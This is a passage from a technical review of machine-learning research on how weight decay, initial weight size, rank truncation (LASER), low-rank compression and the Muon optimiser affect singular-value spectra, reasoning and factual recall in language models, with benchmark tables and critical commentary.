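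Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*. They trained 0.9-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and 2.4-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. The ordinary models used γ = 0.5 and weight decay of 0.1. The complexity-controlled models used weight decay of 1, with γ = 1 for the smaller model and 0.58 for the larger one. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

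| Benchmark | 0.9B, ordinary | 0.9B, smaller weights | 2.4B, ordinary | 2.4B, smaller weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 21.8 | 40.2 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 5.9 | 11.5 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 57.7 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 76.9 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 49.9 | 52.5 | 60.4 | 64.4 |
| Harder exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 17.6 | 21.5 | 30.6 | 30.1 |

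The smaller model gained an average of 4.6 points across all 15 benchmarks, and the larger one gained 3.4. The only loss was half a point on MMLU-Pro. Scores on school maths improved most, but they also rose on questions that depend mainly on knowledge, so these benchmarks show no sign of the harm to memory that Zhang and colleagues feared.

The researchers changed the initial weights and the decay together, so we cannot tell from the scores which change helped. In the larger model, decay probably mattered more, because it rose tenfold while the change in γ only roughly halved the initial weights of a layer with 2,048 inputs. Hang and colleagues chose this milder value of γ because smaller initial weights caused sudden jumps in the loss, and they added extra normalisation layers to keep training stable.

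In smaller models with 180 million parameters, the largest singular value made up a greater share of the total in the query and key matrices when initial weights were smaller and decay was stronger. Benchmark scores also rose as the norm of the weights fell. As in the arithmetic task, the size of the weights and the shape of their spectra changed together, so either could explain the improvement.

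### Weight decay in attention layers

Kobayashi and colleagues varied weight decay separately in the attention layers and the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, of a 125-million-parameter language model. They trained on 10 billion tokens and measured perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Decay in feed-forward layers | No decay in attention | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
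|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

An attention decay of 0.1 was best in every row. Exempting the attention layers from decay made the model worse, and so did raising their decay to 0.25. The best model had strong decay in its feed-forward layers and weaker decay in its attention layers.

Stronger decay always lowered the rank of the attention products, so some reduction in rank accompanied better predictions and too much accompanied worse ones. But the differences were small, and decay in the feed-forward layers mattered more. The theorem about products of matrices does not cover those layers, so most of the benefit of weight decay here may have come from something other than a nuclear norm penalty.

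The theorem seems relevant to large models. In the published weights of the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the weight decay penalty on each pair of attention matrices was almost equal to the nuclear norm of their product. Training had thus reached the state in which the two penalties coincide.

### Deleting small singular values after training

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, changed the spectra of language models without further training. Their method, LASER, keeps the largest singular values of one chosen weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Unlike soft-thresholding, it does not shrink the values it keeps.

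For each model and task, the researchers tried different matrices, layers and amounts of reduction on 20 per cent of the questions. They then tested the best combination on the other 80 per cent. The table shows accuracy in per cent for GPT-J (six billion parameters) and LLaMA 2 (seven billion).

| Task | GPT-J | GPT-J with LASER | LLaMA 2 | LLaMA 2 with LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about people and places (CounterFact) | 13.1 | 24.0 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
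| Facts from Wikidata | 51.8 | 65.9 | 59.5 | 62.0 |
| Checking factual claims (FEVER) | 50.2 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 64.5 |
| Gender from a biography | 70.9 | 97.5 | 75.5 | 88.4 |
| Profession from a biography | 75.6 | 82.1 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 54.9 | 55.6 | 50.5 | 56.2 |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 37.1 | 38.3 | 44.8 | 63.4 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 19.6 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 17.2 |

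The gains came mainly from feed-forward layers late in the model. In GPT-J, reducing early feed-forward layers made the answers worse, and reductions began to help at around layer 20. Removing many singular values from attention matrices did not do much harm or bring much benefit. Reducing several layers at once raised GPT-J's score on CounterFact further, to 29.2 per cent.

Most of these tasks test knowledge, despite the claim of better reasoning in the paper's subtitle. Scores hardly changed on HotpotQA, which requires the model to combine facts. The largest gain on a reasoning task was LLaMA 2's on questions about beliefs, but it is hard to interpret. These questions have two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. GPT-J and a third model, RoBERTa, both scored exactly 37.1 per cent before LASER, which suggests that both gave the same answer to every question. LASER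 may have changed which answer LLaMA 2 tended to give without improving its reasoning.

The method also worsened GPT-J's perplexity on its own training data, which rose from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0. Sharma and colleagues chose a different reduction for each task, so the results in the table do not come from a single improved model.

### Why LASER might help

On CounterFact, GPT-J improved most on facts that appeared rarely in its training data. Before the change, it often answered these questions with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from its small singular values alone, the model gave common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the small singular values hold competing answers, which override facts that the model has learned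 only weakly.

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) offer a more specific explanation. They propose that feed-forward layers store simple word associations, such as "the" after "in", while attention layers gather information from earlier in the text. Weakening a feed-forward layer should then give that information more influence. In the language model Pythia-1B, given the prompt "Madrid is located in", LASER lowered the probability of "the" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300.

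To study this in a simpler setting, the researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sequences with a recurring trigger symbol. The trigger was followed half the time by that sequence's own correct answer and half the time by a noise symbol that was the same in every sequence. After training, the transformer predicted the noise symbol with a probability of about 0.5, matching its frequency after the trigger. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, the transformer predicted the correct answer with a probability of about 0.98. That feed-forward layer had learned to predict the noise symbol, while the attention layer had learned to find the correct answer.

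The transformer learned the noise before it learned to find the answer, probably because the noise was the same in every sequence while the answer changed. Removing a whole layer doesn't explain why the unwanted associations lie in the small singular values. Chen and colleagues come closer to explaining this with a transformer that has no feed-forward layers. The noise occupied a single direction in an attention matrix, and truncation could filter it out when it was infrequent.

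This explanation also suggests that LASER adds no new knowledge about Madrid to the model. "The" is a good continuation, as in "Madrid is located in the centre of Spain", but it counts as wrong on the test. Part of LASER's benefit may come from making the model answer in the form the test requires.

### Newer methods and newer models

Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, made LASER faster. Instead of trying every matrix, they calculate how the loss changes with each singular value:

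∂L/∂σᵢ = uᵢᵀGvᵢ,

where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix. They use 100 examples to choose the most promising matrices, and sometimes split a matrix into blocks of rows and reduce each block separately. They report accuracy gains of up to 24.6 points and speed-ups of up to 52 times. In their view, 100 examples are enough because adapting to a task depends mostly on the style of its questions and answers. This supports the idea that LASER partly changes the form of the answers.

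The researchers' selection rule looks wrong as stated. It favours matrices whose small singular values have negative derivatives, but a negative derivative means increasing the singular value would lower the loss. The code may use the opposite sign. They tested GPT-J and RoBERTa, which are both older than LASER. One of the researchers, Pratyusha Sharma, also developed LASER, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication of its gains on current language models.

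Researchers have, however, shrunk newer models by removing small singular values. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) compares ways of reducing the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 90 per cent of its size. The table shows accuracy (%) when every matrix shrinks by the same proportion and when an algorithm learns how much to cut from each.

| Task | Original | Equal cuts | Learned cuts |
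|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions without answer choices (NQOpen) | 29.0 | 3.1 | 19.6 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.1 | 37.6 | 44.8 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 79.7 | 70.1 | 77.7 |

Equal cuts almost eliminated the model's ability to answer factual questions. The raw scores exaggerate the contrast between tasks, because random guessing gives 25 per cent on MMLU, 50 per cent on PIQA and almost nothing on NQOpen. But the contrast remains after correcting for guessing, as equal cuts removed 89 per cent of the above-chance score on NQOpen, 66 per cent on MMLU and 32 per cent on PIQA.

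Choosing the cuts layer by layer also helped in a larger model. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) reports a perplexity of 4.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reduced to 80 per cent of its size, compared with 7.94 for equal cuts to every layer.

These experiments show that many small singular values are necessary in most layers, especially for recalling facts, which rules out the idea that they are mostly noise. The results do not contradict LASER, which changes only one or a few matrices, chosen for a particular task.

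### Orthogonalised updates and factual recall

Muon strengthens all singular directions of a matrix at similar rates, which might help a model learn facts that need many directions. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small mathematical model, where a fact links a subject and a relation to an answer. For example, "France" and "capital" lead to "Paris". A single attention layer without the usual softmax must find the subject and relation in a sequence of otherwise irrelevant symbols, then give the answer.

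There are usually more subjects than relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, each subject appears in one example out of 64 and each relation in one out of 16. Ordinary gradient descent therefore learns the relations first, and for a while the model can predict that the answer is a capital but not which one. Li and colleagues prove that learning the subjects takes roughly √(S/R) times as long as learning the relations, where S and R are the numbers of subjects and relations. This factor is 2 for 64 subjects and 16 relations, and would be 10 for 10,000 subjects and 100 relations.

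With idealised Muon, the factor stays close to 1 however many subjects there are. Idealised Muon also avoids the late slowdown of ordinary gradient descent, where the gradient shrinks as the predictions improve and the error therefore falls only slightly faster than 1/T after training time T. Idealised Muon's updates do not shrink with the gradient, and its error falls roughly exponentially in a power of T.

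An idealised version of Adam learned subjects and relations together, relations first or even subjects first, depending on which vectors represented the symbols.

The theorem assumes exact gradients, fixed and mutually perpendicular symbol vectors, and starting weights with a special symmetry. It describes how quickly the model learns facts that all appear in its training data. Dragutinović and colleagues tested new combinations and found that the same even treatment of directions stopped their network from finding the structure that the translation tasks shared. Li and colleagues consider the two results consistent, since learning every detail helps with the first task, while the second depends on finding what the examples have in common.

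### Do reasoning and recall need different spectra?

A small example shows why they might. Suppose a matrix must send each of 100 perpendicular input vectors to its own output vector, and the outputs are also perpendicular and equally long. The matrix has 100 equal singular values, and setting any of them to zero makes some outputs wrong. If the inputs instead fall into five groups of 20, and all inputs in a group share an output, five nonzero singular values are enough. A rule that applies to many examples resembles this second case more than a set of unrelated facts does, since unrelated facts each need their own output.

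The heavy loss of factual recall under equal cuts fits this picture, as does the low stable rank of the transformers that learned the four operations. But Hang and colleagues' language models improved on both maths and knowledge questions, even though their query and key matrices had more uneven spectra. LASER also improved recall by lowering the rank of a late feed-forward layer.

These results could all be true if different layers need different spectra. A model might store many facts in some feed-forward matrices and still benefit from low rank in the attention layers that select information, or in late layers that favour common words. The perplexities measured by Kobayashi and colleagues also suggest that attention and feed-forward layers need different amounts of weight decay.

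An experiment could test this by penalising the nuclear norm in only one type of layer, rescaling the weights to keep their Frobenius norm unchanged, and measuring recall and rule-learning separately. Andriianov and colleagues have trained language models with a nuclear norm penalty, but they tested accuracy on science questions and everyday reasoning, which draw on both abilities.
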